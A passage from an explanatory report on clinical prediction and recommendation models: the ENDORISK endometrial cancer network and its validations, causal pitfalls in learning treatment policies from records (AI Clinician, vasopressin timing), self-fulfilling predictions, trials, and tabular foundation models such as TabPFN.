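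The 77.7% therefore comes almost entirely from combining tables learned on women who had some of the findings. The four findings together multiply the odds of metastases by 37. If they partly repeat each other in a way the arrows do not capture, this factor is too large. Halving it would lower the risk to 64%, and quartering it would lower the risk to 47%. A surgeon would probably want to examine the nodes at any of these risks, so the error might not change the operation. It would matter more to a woman who was told that she almost certainly had metastases.

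### Tests in Norway and Tübingen

Reijnen and colleagues tested the finished network on 446 Norwegian women, all of whom had lymph nodes removed. Fifty-two (11.7%) had metastases. The AUC was 0.82 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.88). The ratio of predicted to observed metastases was 1.01 (interval 0.77 to 1.32), so the average prediction was about right but could have been a quarter too low or a third too high. The Brier score was 0.09, slightly better than the 0.103 from predicting an 11.7% risk for every woman.

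Many findings were missing in this cohort too, including CA125 for 88% of the women and the scan result for 72%. The missing data make this a realistic test of partial observations but leave the effect of those two findings nearly untested. The Norwegian records also combined grades 1 and 2, which makes it impossible to check the 77.7% example against them.

Grube, Reijnen and colleagues (2022), in *Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients*, applied the same network to 247 women from Tübingen in Germany, 20 of whom had metastases. The AUC was 0.85 (interval 0.76 to 0.94). The team excluded almost half of the hospital's patients because of missing data, but found no significant differences in age, grade, stage or tumour type between the included and excluded women.

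| Predicted risk | Metastases in Norway | Metastases in Tübingen |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 0 of 24 (0%) | 1 of 67 (1.5%) |
| 1% to 5% | 4 of 225 (1.8%) | 0 of 89 (0%) |
| 6% to 15% | 14 of 84 (17%) | 7 of 57 (12%) |
| 16% to 25% | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| above 25% | 25 of 70 (36%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Groups with higher predictions also have higher observed frequencies, and most of the observed frequencies fall within the predicted range. The last group combines every prediction above 25%, so the table cannot show whether a prediction near 80% is accurate.

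The network predicted survival less consistently. The AUC for five-year survival was 0.82 in the Norwegian cohort and 0.84 in a Dutch cohort of 384 women, but 0.70 in Tübingen, where the network overestimated survival.

### Two meanings of a false-negative rate

Of the 446 Norwegian women, 249 had a predicted risk below 5%, and four of these had metastases. The paper reports this as a false-negative rate of 1.6%. The term usually means the share of patients with the condition whom a test misses, which here is 4 of the 52 women with metastases, or 7.7%. The 95% interval for that share is wide, about 3% to 18%, because there were so few cases.

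The 1.6% is the risk of metastasis for a woman whom ENDORISK classifies as low-risk, so she needs this figure when deciding about surgery. The 7.7% is the share of metastases a hospital would miss if it followed this cut-off. The gap between the two figures widens as the cut-off rises, as Grube and colleagues' results for Tübingen show.

| Test | Cut-off | Women below the cut-off | Metastases among them | Share of all women with metastases |
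|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5% | 249 | 4 (1.6%) | 7.7% |
| Tübingen | 5% | 156 | 1 (0.6%) | 5% |
| Tübingen | 10% | 190 | 7 (3.7%) | 35% |
| Tübingen | 25% | 230 | 12 (5.2%) | 60% |

At a cut-off of 25%, the network misses more than half of the women with metastases, yet the rate as Grube and colleagues define it is still only 5.2%. Because metastases are uncommon, even a useless model would have a low rate by this definition. For example, a model that called every Tübingen patient low-risk would have a rate of 8.1%.

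### Advanced cancers in Brno

In *External validation study of endometrial cancer preoperative risk stratification model (ENDORISK)*, Vinklerová, Ovesná and colleagues (2022) tested the network at the University Hospital Brno in Czechia. Node status was known for 226 women, 41 of whom had metastases. ENDORISK predicted 31.2 cases, giving a ratio of predicted to observed cases of 0.76, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.03. The AUC was 0.84.

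The high frequency of metastases (18%) partly reflects whom the surgeons chose to examine. Until 2019, the hospital removed lymph nodes only from women it considered high-risk. It then switched to sentinel node biopsy, in which surgeons remove only the first nodes that drain the tumour, and used it for everyone.

The underestimate could be due to chance, but it was concentrated in advanced cancers. Among women whose scans suggested metastases, the average predicted risk was 51%, but all of them had metastases. The predictions for this group were therefore too low, although the 77.7% example might raise the concern that they would be too high. Survival predictions had a similar limit. Even with the worst possible findings entered, the network gave a 66% chance of surviving five years, while published survival is 48% for stage III and 15% for stage IV. Vinklerová and colleagues rate ENDORISK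 among the best models of its kind but conclude that it needs improvement before clinical use.

### ENDORISK-2

*ENDORISK-2* (Lombaers, Reijnen and colleagues, 2025) extends the network with two molecular features of the tumour (mutations in the POLE gene and microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair) and a node for how deeply the tumour appears, on ultrasound or MRI, to have grown into the womb's muscle. Only 102 training patients had that measurement, so the team calculated the node's table from accuracy figures in published reviews. This is reasonable if scans at the user's hospital are as accurate as those in the reviews. The team also reversed two arrows to match clinical knowledge of how tumours grow, which shows that the directions in the first version were partly a matter of judgment.

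The AUC for metastases was 0.85 in Brno and 0.86 in Tübingen, almost the same as before. Neither cohort had enough data to test all the additions. The Tübingen records had no scans, and in Brno only 139 of the 581 women had molecular results, including just two with a POLE mutation. Grube and colleagues had also used the Tübingen cohort, with the same 20 women with metastases. The 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.77 to 0.96.

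Results were weaker for high-grade tumours. Among women below the cut-off, up to 17% of those with high-grade tumours in Brno had metastases, compared with at most 5.5% of those with low-grade tumours. Lombaers and colleagues suggest that the training cohort contained too few non-endometrioid cancers. The small number of these cancers had already made it hard to judge tumour type.

For low-grade tumours, they report false-negative rates of 4.3% in Brno and 2.2% in Tübingen at a 10% cut-off. They call these rates lower than or comparable to the 4% rate of sentinel node biopsy and argue that surgeons could safely leave the nodes alone. But researchers normally calculate the sentinel rate among patients who have metastases. If the 4% follows that convention, the comparable figure for ENDORISK-2 is much higher. With the smaller sets of findings that the team tested, the network detected between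 61% and 75% of metastases at this cut-off, so it missed between 25% and 39%. (Those figures include all grades, and the paper gives no separate ones for low-grade tumours.)

### Hospitals that supplied patients twice

Testing a model at a hospital that supplied training patients gives weaker evidence of how well it will work at other hospitals, even if the test patients are new. Two of the ten training hospitals, in Bergen and Brno, also contributed to tests of metastasis prediction.

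| Test | Hospital also supplied training patients | Same patients in both |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2020 | yes (Bergen) | not stated |
| Tübingen, 2022 and 2025 | no | no sign of any |
| Brno, 2022 | yes | no, 150 training patients removed |
| Brno, 2025 | yes | not stated |

The Norwegian women had surgery between 2001 and 2010, within the period covered by the training data, so some of them may also be in that data. The Dutch survival test may also include training patients, because Nijmegen was one of the hospitals that supplied training data and the treatment periods overlap.

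The 2025 Brno figures are harder to interpret. The methods section of the ENDORISK-2 paper describes 425 women from Brno, as in 2022, but the results cover 581. The paper does not explain the extra 156, a number close to the 150 training patients whom Vinklerová and colleagues had removed. That may be a coincidence, since the extra women could have come from elsewhere in the hospital's database. The developers could settle both questions by matching patient records.

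Tübingen is therefore the only clearly new hospital where anyone has tested ENDORISK's prediction of metastases, and that test included 20 women with metastases. ENDORISK's developers also co-authored the paper reporting each test.

### The case for the model

The developers begin with the weaknesses of current practice. Doctors' usual risk groups miss many metastases, and only one earlier model had reached an AUC above 0.75 in an independent comparison. Routinely removing lymph nodes in early-stage disease does not improve survival and causes complications in 15% to 20% of patients. Sentinel node biopsy is gentler, but it adds about half an hour to the operation and fails to find the node in 20% to 25% of patients. Even an imperfect model can therefore help with these decisions.

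ENDORISK also uses inexpensive findings, works when some are missing, and shows the relations it assumes. Its AUC for metastases stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 in three countries. Reijnen and colleagues calculated that using the network to choose patients for treatment in the Norwegian cohort gave better results than treating everyone or no one at any risk threshold from 5% to 55%.

The evidence is best for women with very low predicted risks. Across Norway and Tübingen, 405 women had predicted risks below the 5% cut-off, and five (1.2%) had metastases. The 95% interval is about 0.5% to 3%, so the true frequency in such patients was probably below 5%. This supports using ENDORISK to identify low-risk women in similar hospitals, especially when surgery is unusually dangerous or sentinel node biopsy has failed. It does not support using a 10% cut-off or relying on the exact figure when the predicted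 risk is high.

The published tests also do not compare ENDORISK with surgeons' own judgment. The 2020 paper compares it with tumour grade alone, which is an easy standard to beat because surgeons also see the scans and blood results.

### The prospective study

The developers have said since 2020 that the network needs prospective evaluation. Radboud University Medical Center's *ENDORISK clinical implementation study* (2025) is the protocol for that evaluation, registered as NCT07200466. A copy of the registry record on Syfrah, last updated in March 2026, gives a start date of 23 October 2025 and a target of 735 women with early-stage cancer at 14 Dutch hospitals. Seven of the hospitals were recruiting as of that update. A copy on TrialX dated 13 May 2026 lists the study as still recruiting.

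Two regions start using ENDORISK a year apart. The researchers compare the women treated with it to women who received standard care from March 2022 onwards. They do not assign patients at random, so other changes in care over those years could affect the comparison. Women with high-grade tumours learn their predicted risk but still receive standard care, which is cautious given the weaker results for that group.

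The main outcomes, due in October 2027, are how many women choose to have their nodes examined, how many of those women have metastases, and how well informed and involved the patients feel. These outcomes don't include the metastases that ENDORISK misses, because women who keep their nodes have no confirmed node status. Missed metastases could appear later as recurrences or deaths, and the study will follow survival for five years, until 2032.

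The study also tests a different use of ENDORISK from the one the published papers emphasise. According to the registry record, these hospitals' standard treatment for a low-grade tumour is to remove the womb and ovaries without examining the nodes. The main change ENDORISK can make for these women is to add node surgery when the predicted risk is high. Good results would support that use, but they would provide little evidence on whether hospitals that now examine every woman's nodes could safely stop.

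## Deciding whether a prediction can justify a recommended action

A surgeon who knew the exact risk that a woman's cancer had spread could not tell from that alone whether removing her lymph nodes would help her. Analysts often estimate the effect of removal from the same records they use to estimate the risk, and this estimate can be badly wrong because of how doctors chose treatments in the past.

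### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This pattern was real, because doctors considered asthma dangerous in pneumonia and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see.

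Suppose 100 pneumonia patients with asthma all go to intensive care and five die, while 20 would have died at home. A predicted risk of 5% is correct for future patients who also get intensive care, and it would pass external validation wherever doctors follow the same practice. But a hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% would send home all 100 of these patients, and 15 more of them would die.

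### Treated patients and the effect of treatment

Suppose doctors gave a treatment to 155 of the 500 patients in the example cohort, most of them severe cases.

| Severity | Treated patients | Events among them | Untreated patients | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 115 | 23 (20%) | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Mild | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 320 | 16 (5%) |
| All | 155 | 24 (15%) | 345 | 26 (8%) |

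Treatment halves the risk in both severe and mild cases, yet treated patients had the event twice as often as untreated patients. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

P(event | treated) is the frequency among the patients whom doctors chose to treat, or 15%. P(event | do(treated)), in Judea Pearl's notation, is the frequency if doctors treated everyone regardless of severity. To calculate it from a causal network, the analyst deletes the arrows into the treatment node and sets treatment to "yes". Severity then keeps its frequency in the whole cohort, where 28% of cases are severe:

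P(event | do(treated)) = Σ P(severity) × P(event | treated, severity) = 0.28 × 20% + 0.72 × 2.5% = 7.4%

The same calculation for no treatment gives 14.8%. The network's prediction of a 15% risk for a treated patient can therefore be correct when nothing else is known about the patient, but anyone who took it as the effect of treatment would withhold a treatment that halves the risk.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) lists what such a correction assumes. The records must include every confounder and show the treatment each patient actually received. The treatment must mean the same thing for everyone, and treating one patient must not affect another. No amount of data can confirm that the records include every confounder. If nobody had recorded severity, an analyst would see only the bottom row of the table. The analyst should also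 leave out anything measured after treatment began, because the treatment may already have changed it.

The correction also requires overlap: every kind of patient must have had some chance of each treatment. A patient's probability of getting the treatment is called the propensity score, here 82% for severe cases and 11% for mild ones. The pneumonia records had no overlap for patients with asthma, since doctors sent none of them home. Gutman and colleagues point out that if a model predicts perfectly who gets treated, overlap is missing. Even partial overlap can leave very little information. The 2.5% rate for treated mild cases comes from one event in 40 patients, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 13%, which is too little to tell whether treatment helps or harms them.

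### Adding actions and values to the network

An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. A decision node lists the available actions, and the arrows into it show what the doctor knows when choosing. A utility node gives a value to each combination of action and outcome. Software then recommends the action with the highest expected value.

In the three-node network, suppose an operation causes the patient 1 unit of harm, untreated disease causes 10 units, and the operation always cures the disease. At a disease risk of p, not operating causes 10p units of harm on average, so the threshold for operating is a 10% risk. A patient with the symptom and no test result has a 25% risk. Not operating would cause 2.5 units of harm on average, so the diagram's recommendation is surgery. After a negative test, the risk is 7% and the average harm from not operating is 0.7 units,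 so the recommendation changes to not operating.

Written as a risk instead of odds, the earlier rule for weighing the harm H of an unnecessary operation against the benefit B of a necessary one is

t = H / (H + B)

The risk threshold for surgery depends on how well the operation works. Suppose the operation does 1 unit of harm and uncured disease does 10. If surgery cures every patient with the disease, it is justified when the probability of disease, p, is above 10%. If it cures only half of them, the expected harm is 1 + 5p with surgery and 10p without it, so the threshold doubles to 20%. The predicted risks don't change, but a patient with a 15% risk should no longer have surgery. The cure rate is a do-probability, meaning the probability of a cure if the surgeon operates, and a network built to predict disease has no table for it.

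Net benefit measures how well a policy based on a threshold t would work in a group of n patients:

net benefit = (treated patients with the disease) / n − (treated patients without it) / n × t / (1 − t)

The table applies this to the 500 patients in the example cohort.

| Policy | Operations on patients with the disease | Operations on patients without it | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 40% threshold |
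|---|---|---|---|---|
| operate on everyone | 50 | 450 | 0 | −0.50 |
| operate after a positive test | 40 | 45 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| operate if the patient has the symptom and a positive test | 24 | 9 | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| operate on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to seven necessary operations per 100 patients and no unnecessary ones. The network would recommend the second policy at a 10% threshold and the third at 40%, each the best choice in its column. Unlike the AUC, net benefit gets worse when predictions are too high. If the network doubled every patient's predicted odds, a patient with the symptom and a negative test would have a predicted risk of 13%. At a 10% threshold, surgeons would then operate on another 6 patients with the disease and 81 without it, and net benefit would fall from 0.070 to 0.064.

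However, net benefit does not account for how past treatment affected outcomes. In the pneumonia records, a patient with asthma who survived because of intensive care would count as someone the hospital could safely have sent home.

### Picking the treatment that looks best

Chance can also mislead an analyst, even when there is no confounding. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 20 patients to each of five treatments, and every treatment works in exactly 50% of patients. The observed success rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The highest of the five rates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, or about 63%. If the hospital chose that treatment, it would expect about 63 successes in the next 100 patients but get about 50.

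Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest introduces an upward bias that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. With 25 treatments, the chosen one would appear to work in about 72% of patients. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the overestimate. A recommendation model is especially prone to this bias because it chooses the highest estimate for every kind of patient, often from a handful of records each.

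An analyst can reduce the bias by shrinking the estimates towards their average before comparing them, or by estimating the top-ranked treatment's success rate again in new patients. A pessimistic rule instead ranks treatments by the lower end of their intervals. If treatment A worked in 4 of 5 patients and treatment B in 140 of 200, A has the higher observed rate, 80% against 70%, but the lower end of the 95% interval is 38% for A and 63% for B, so B ranks first. However, this rule favours the treatments doctors already use most. A better treatment with few patients may never rank first, and nobody would then collect the data to show that it is better.

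### Decisions that follow one another

Treatment in intensive care involves many decisions, each of which affects the patient's condition at the next one. A Markov decision process describes such a sequence with states, actions and rewards. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

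Doctors rarely know a patient's true state, though. A partially observed decision process treats the state as hidden and keeps a probability for each possible state, called a belief. After an action, the belief changes in two steps. Suppose a patient has a 25% chance of being in a dangerous state, and fluids resolve that state half the time and never cause it. After fluids, the chance is 12.5%. Then the doctor finds low blood pressure, which occurs in 80% of patients in the dangerous state and 10% of the others. Bayes' theorem gives

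(0.125 × 0.8) / (0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.1) = 53%

This is the same updating that a Bayesian network does, repeated over time. Ordering a test is also an action, and its value comes from the later decisions it improves. A model that uses only current measurements can fail to distinguish between patients who need different care, such as one whose blood pressure is falling and one whose is recovering. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) call this state aliasing in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians judge AI studies.

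To judge a new policy from old records, analysts use off-policy evaluation. A common form, importance weighting, keeps the patients whose care matched the new policy and gives more weight to those whose care was unusual. To estimate the effect of treating everyone in the example cohort, an analyst counts each treated severe case as 140 / 115 = 1.2 patients and each treated mild case as 360 / 40 = 9 patients. The weighted number of events is 23 × 1.2 + 1 × 9 = 37 in 500, or 7.4%, which matches the earlier calculation. But the only event among treated mild cases now counts nine times. The effective sample size is

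(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 500² / 3,410 = 73

so the records of 500 patients carry about as much information as 73 patients treated under the new policy.

For a sequence of decisions, a patient's weight is a product with one factor per decision:

w = ∏ P(action | history, under the new policy) / P(action | history, under the doctors)

A patient's record gets zero weight if a fixed policy would have chosen differently at any step. Suppose each patient needs ten two-way decisions and doctors made them at random. The chance that a patient's decisions all match the policy is 1 in 1,024. Among 500 patients, an average of about 0.5 would match, and there is a 61% chance that none would.

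| Chance that the doctor's choice matches the policy at each decision | Expected number of 500 patients who match all ten times |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 90% | 174 |

Estimates from the records are reliable mainly for policies close to what doctors already do, and policies that would make large changes are the hardest to evaluate.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). It grouped patients into 750 states and, for every four hours of care, chose among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The team trained it on about 17,000 admissions to one Boston hospital and tested it on records from other American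 hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones. This comparison may be confounded, because patients who needed unusual doses may have been sicker to begin with.

The team also chose the policy from 500 candidate models by picking the one with the highest lower confidence bound. This pessimistic rule reduces the optimizer's curse but does not remove it.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined the treatments recommended for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense. An average over thousands of patients can hide poor recommendations for individuals. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues advised readers of any such study to ask whether the model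 had all the information doctors used, how many patients actually contributed to the evaluation, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future patients. Komorowski co-authored the guidelines, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

The original paper called for prospective trials. The developers later published more details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician* (2019). Those details could clarify how the policy worked, but could not show that following it saves lives.

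### A learned rule for vasopressin

Later work addressed narrower decisions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied only when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained a reinforcement learning model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The model assessed whether to start vasopressin every hour for up to 120 hours.

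| In the 227 hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

After adjustment for recorded confounders, the odds of death were lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simpler rules did worse than the doctors.

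The rule differs so much from practice that few patients were treated according to it. Of the 2,362 patients for whom it recommended vasopressin and who received the drug, only 338 (14%) started in the recommended hour. If these counts refer to the external hospitals, about 509 more patients neither received vasopressin nor had it recommended, and fewer than one patient in ten matched the rule throughout. The odds ratio uses more of the data because it compares care hour by hour, but this also makes it less direct evidence about following the rule from start to finish.

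The result also depends on modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward the same weight, or reduced the discount factor (the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now) from 0.99 to 0.95.

Murray and colleagues criticise the reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so many small reductions could outweigh a death. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 per hour makes this worse, because a death at hour 120 counts for only about 6 points at the start. They also say that the simpler rules called for waiting longer than current guidelines suggest, which made them easy to outperform.

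The records did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues add that the records also lacked information on appropriate antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement with the rule and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, a risk ratio of about 1.27 would make the result statistically non-significant. Good early care in general could plausibly have an association that strong, because attentive teams may start both vasopressin and antibiotics sooner. Two of the Kalimouttou team's checks for such bias tested for effects that should not exist and found none, though their intervals were wide.

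Randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs suggest a smaller effect, if any. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not test the learned timing, so they do not refute it, but they are a reason to expect a smaller benefit than the records suggest.

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Even so, the finding has begun to enter clinical advice. A 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, cites it in support of starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses, but calls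 the best timing uncertain. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a blog post from the critical-care society SCCM, relies on a different observational study and argues that the severity of shock matters more than any time limit.

### Recommending only where the data allow it

Gutman and colleagues propose a procedure called the Target Recommendation System, which can end with a decision not to build a model. The team first defines one decision at one point in time, with few options, an outcome that matters to patients and no clear guideline. A guideline would remove overlap, because nearly all patients of a given kind would get the same treatment. Clinicians then help list the confounders. The analyst estimates treatment effects only after these steps.

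The finished policy can recommend a treatment or defer to the doctor. It defers when a patient's propensity score is extreme, or when the interval for the treatment effect includes both benefit and harm. To estimate the policy's value, the analyst assumes that deferred patients do as well as they did before:

value = share with a recommendation × estimated outcome if followed + share deferred × observed outcome

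Gutman and colleagues tried the procedure on patients with heart failure whose kidneys began to fail in hospital. Diuretics relieve the heart but can strain the kidneys, and guidelines do not settle the dose. The two options were to reduce the dose, or to keep or raise it. The team used data from 2,157 hospital stays at one centre and held back 530 for testing. The outcome was how far creatinine, a marker of kidney function, returned to its level at admission. The estimates below come from a doubly robust method, which combines importance weighting with a model of the outcome and is correct if either part is.

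| Policy | Estimated return to the admission level |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 45.8% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 40.9% |
| Reduce the dose for everyone | 37.6% |
| Random choice, in the same proportions as the doctors | 22.8% |
| Doctors' actual choices | 22.1% |
| BART (another method based on trees) | 20.2% |
| Keep or raise the dose for everyone | 13.4% |

The two best models, ridge regression and XGBoost, clearly beat the doctors' choices on this outcome, if the records include every important confounder. But the data cannot show that they beat reducing the dose for everyone. Ridge regression beat that policy in 81% of bootstrap samples and XGBoost in 63%. The 81% is also probably too high, because ridge regression was the best of several models compared on the same 530 stays.

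BART predicted creatinine about as accurately as ridge regression in the validation patients, yet its policy was no better than the doctors'. A model can predict outcomes well under each treatment and still estimate the difference between those outcomes poorly.

The doctors were also trying to protect the heart. Reducing the dose for everyone and following the ridge regression policy both did worse than current care on 30-day readmission for heart failure. The XGBoost policy did better than current care on both outcomes. This result is a useful lead, but the readmission analysis did not account for patients who died first, and readmission may have different confounders from the other outcome.

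The model would defer on 208 of the 530 test stays (39%), giving no recommendation. Of these, 69 fell outside the range where both treatments were common. The model deferred on the other 139 when the team allowed for a very small amount of hidden confounding but no chance error in the estimated effects. Deferring this often seems reasonable, since these are the patients for whom the records provide the least evidence.

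The team also ran simulations in which the true value of each policy was known. Doubly robust estimates were usually close to the true value. Importance weighting alone gave one policy, a majority vote among models, a higher estimated value than the best possible policy could achieve, though its true value was well below that.

### Adding hospital records to a small trial

Randomisation removes confounding, but most trials are too small to show which patients benefit. Analysts therefore want to add observational records, which are plentiful but may be biased. *B-CALM* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) describes a method that limits how much these records can contribute.

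The method treats the effect seen in the records as the trial's true effect plus an unknown bias. The analyst states in advance how large the bias might be, as a prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ_b. If outcomes vary between patients with standard deviation σ, then n observational patients are worth

n / (1 + n × σ_b² / σ²)

trial patients. With σ = 2 and σ_b = 0.2, 500 records are worth 83 trial patients, 5,000 are worth 98, and no number is worth more than 100. Ordinary pooling has no such limit, so a large biased data set can overwhelm the trial.

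In simulations with 250 or 500 trial patients and 5,000 observational ones, the method's 90% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time on average, compared with 58% for simple pooling. The method's average error was 0.21, compared with 0.32 for the trial alone. Adding the observational records increased the error in 2% of runs, compared with 29% for pooling. Coverage fell to about 86% when the bias was moderate, which was too small for the method to detect but large enough to affect the results. The simulations did not test how well the method learns to match differently recorded variables, because they used a simplified version without that step.

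Asiaee and Pal also analysed a trial of 385 children at risk of obesity, adding 15,150 children from health records as extra controls. The outcome was a standardised measure of weight for length.

| Analysis | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| trial alone | −0.174 | −0.345 to −0.008 |
| B-CALM | −0.184 | −0.336 to −0.031 |
| simple pooling | −0.191 | −0.313 to −0.074 |

The B-CALM interval is 9.4% narrower than the trial's. Adding about 85 children to the trial would have had the same effect, so each additional trial participant would have narrowed the interval as much as roughly 180 children from the records did. Even this gain depends on a prior that allows only a small difference between the two groups of untreated children. A more sceptical analyst would choose a wider prior and get a result closer to that of the trial alone.

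The method lets a hospital with a few hundred patients use outside records without fully trusting them. It cannot help a hospital that has no randomised patients.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Acting on a model's predictions can produce the harmful self-fulfilling prophecy that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe. Suppose 50% of a group of patients survive with a treatment and 20% without it, and doctors have been treating a third of them. Overall survival is then 30%, which is what a model fitted to their records predicts. If the hospital stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 40%, no one in the group is treated and survival falls to 20%.

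Survival in this group falls to 20%, which means ten more deaths per 100 patients. When analysts refit the model to the new records, it predicts 20% survival and is perfectly calibrated. The low figure now seems to justify withholding treatment. Because nobody in the group gets the treatment any more, there is no overlap (no treated patients to compare with untreated ones), and analysts can no longer detect the mistake from the records.

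A useful model can appear miscalibrated because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of deterioration for a group of patients, doctors respond, and only 10% deteriorate. A routine calibration check would show that the model overestimates risk threefold. Recalibrating it to predict 10% might lead doctors to stop responding, and the risk would return to 30%.

Monitoring calibration after deployment is therefore not enough for a model that influences treatment. Predicting the risk under a stated treatment, such as "risk if we do not operate", helps because that risk does not change when doctors operate more often. But if doctors always follow the model, there will be no untreated high-risk patients to check the prediction against. Checking it then requires deliberately varying some patients' care, ideally at random.

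### Randomising the recommendation

Gutman and colleagues say that the ultimate test of a recommendation model is a clinical trial that compares outcomes with and without its recommendations. If the trial randomises individual patients, a doctor who sees recommendations for some of them may start to treat the others the same way. Randomising whole hospitals or time periods avoids most of this problem.

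*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of when to start vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between starting it when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute and waiting until the dose reached 0.4. The threshold appeared in an electronic order, but doctors could depart from it. Enrolment was due to close in July 2025, and the main outcome is death within 28 days.

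The trial does not test the learned rule, which started vasopressin at a median dose of 0.20. A good result for the lower threshold would support earlier treatment, but hospitals might not need a model if a fixed threshold works. Ideally, a trial of the model would include the fixed threshold as a third arm.

Such trials are rare because they need so many patients. The planners expected about 2,050, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. About 30% of the patients would never need enough medication for the policies to differ, so mortality among the rest would have to fall by nearly 8 percentage points. If the true effect is the 0.95 risk ratio from earlier trials, detecting it would take more than 20,000 patients. Trials of decision-support tools have the same problem, and it is usually worse. If a tool's advice changes the treatment of only one patient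 in five, the average effect is a fifth as large as if it changed every patient's treatment, and the trial needs about 25 times as many patients.

A hospital with 500 patients cannot run such a trial alone. It could join one, or it could use its network only for predictions and leave the choice of treatment to doctors, guided by trials done elsewhere. The predictions can still help doctors choose. If a trial shows that surgery halves the risk of an event, and the proportion is about the same for everyone, surgery lowers a 20% risk by 10 percentage points and a 2% risk by 1 point. For this, the network must give calibrated predictions of patients' risk without surgery, which is much easier to learn from the hospital's records than the effect of surgery.

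## Testing whether pretrained models make up for a small cohort

Clinicians and published studies can supply a prior for the sparse rows of a network's tables. A pretrained model can also supply a prior, which the hospital then does not have to build. Tabular foundation models get their prior from simulated tables, and language models get theirs from text. Either might reduce the chance error in a cohort of 500 patients, but it is less clear that either has any information about the patients a narrow cohort leaves out.

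### Learning from simulated data sets

TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers train it on millions of simulated data sets. For each one, a program generates a random rule that links some predictors to an outcome, uses the rule to simulate cases, and hides some of the outcomes. The transformer learns to predict the hidden outcomes from the rest of the data set. After this pretraining, its weights stay fixed. If a hospital gives it the records of 500 patients and the findings of a new one, it predicts the new patient's risk in a single pass.

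*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced the method. Suppose the program draws a risk from the Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 9 (the earlier prior worth ten patients) and then simulates four patients with that risk. In a million such data sets, the first three patients all have the event in about 4,545, and the fourth patient also has it in about 1,399 of those. A transformer penalized for inaccurate probabilities therefore does best by answering 31% whenever it sees three events in three patients. This is the Bayesian estimate that the Beta formula gave for a table row with those counts, although the transformer was never given the formula.

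With many predictors, the target of the training is

P(event | findings, records) = Σ P(event | findings, rule) × P(rule | records)

The sum includes every rule the program could have drawn, with more weight on rules that fit the hospital's records better. The transformer only approximates this sum. In *Universal priors* (2026), a pretrained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian answer for a prior simple enough that this answer could be calculated. For most priors, the exact answer is too hard to compute, so the approximation can't be checked this way.

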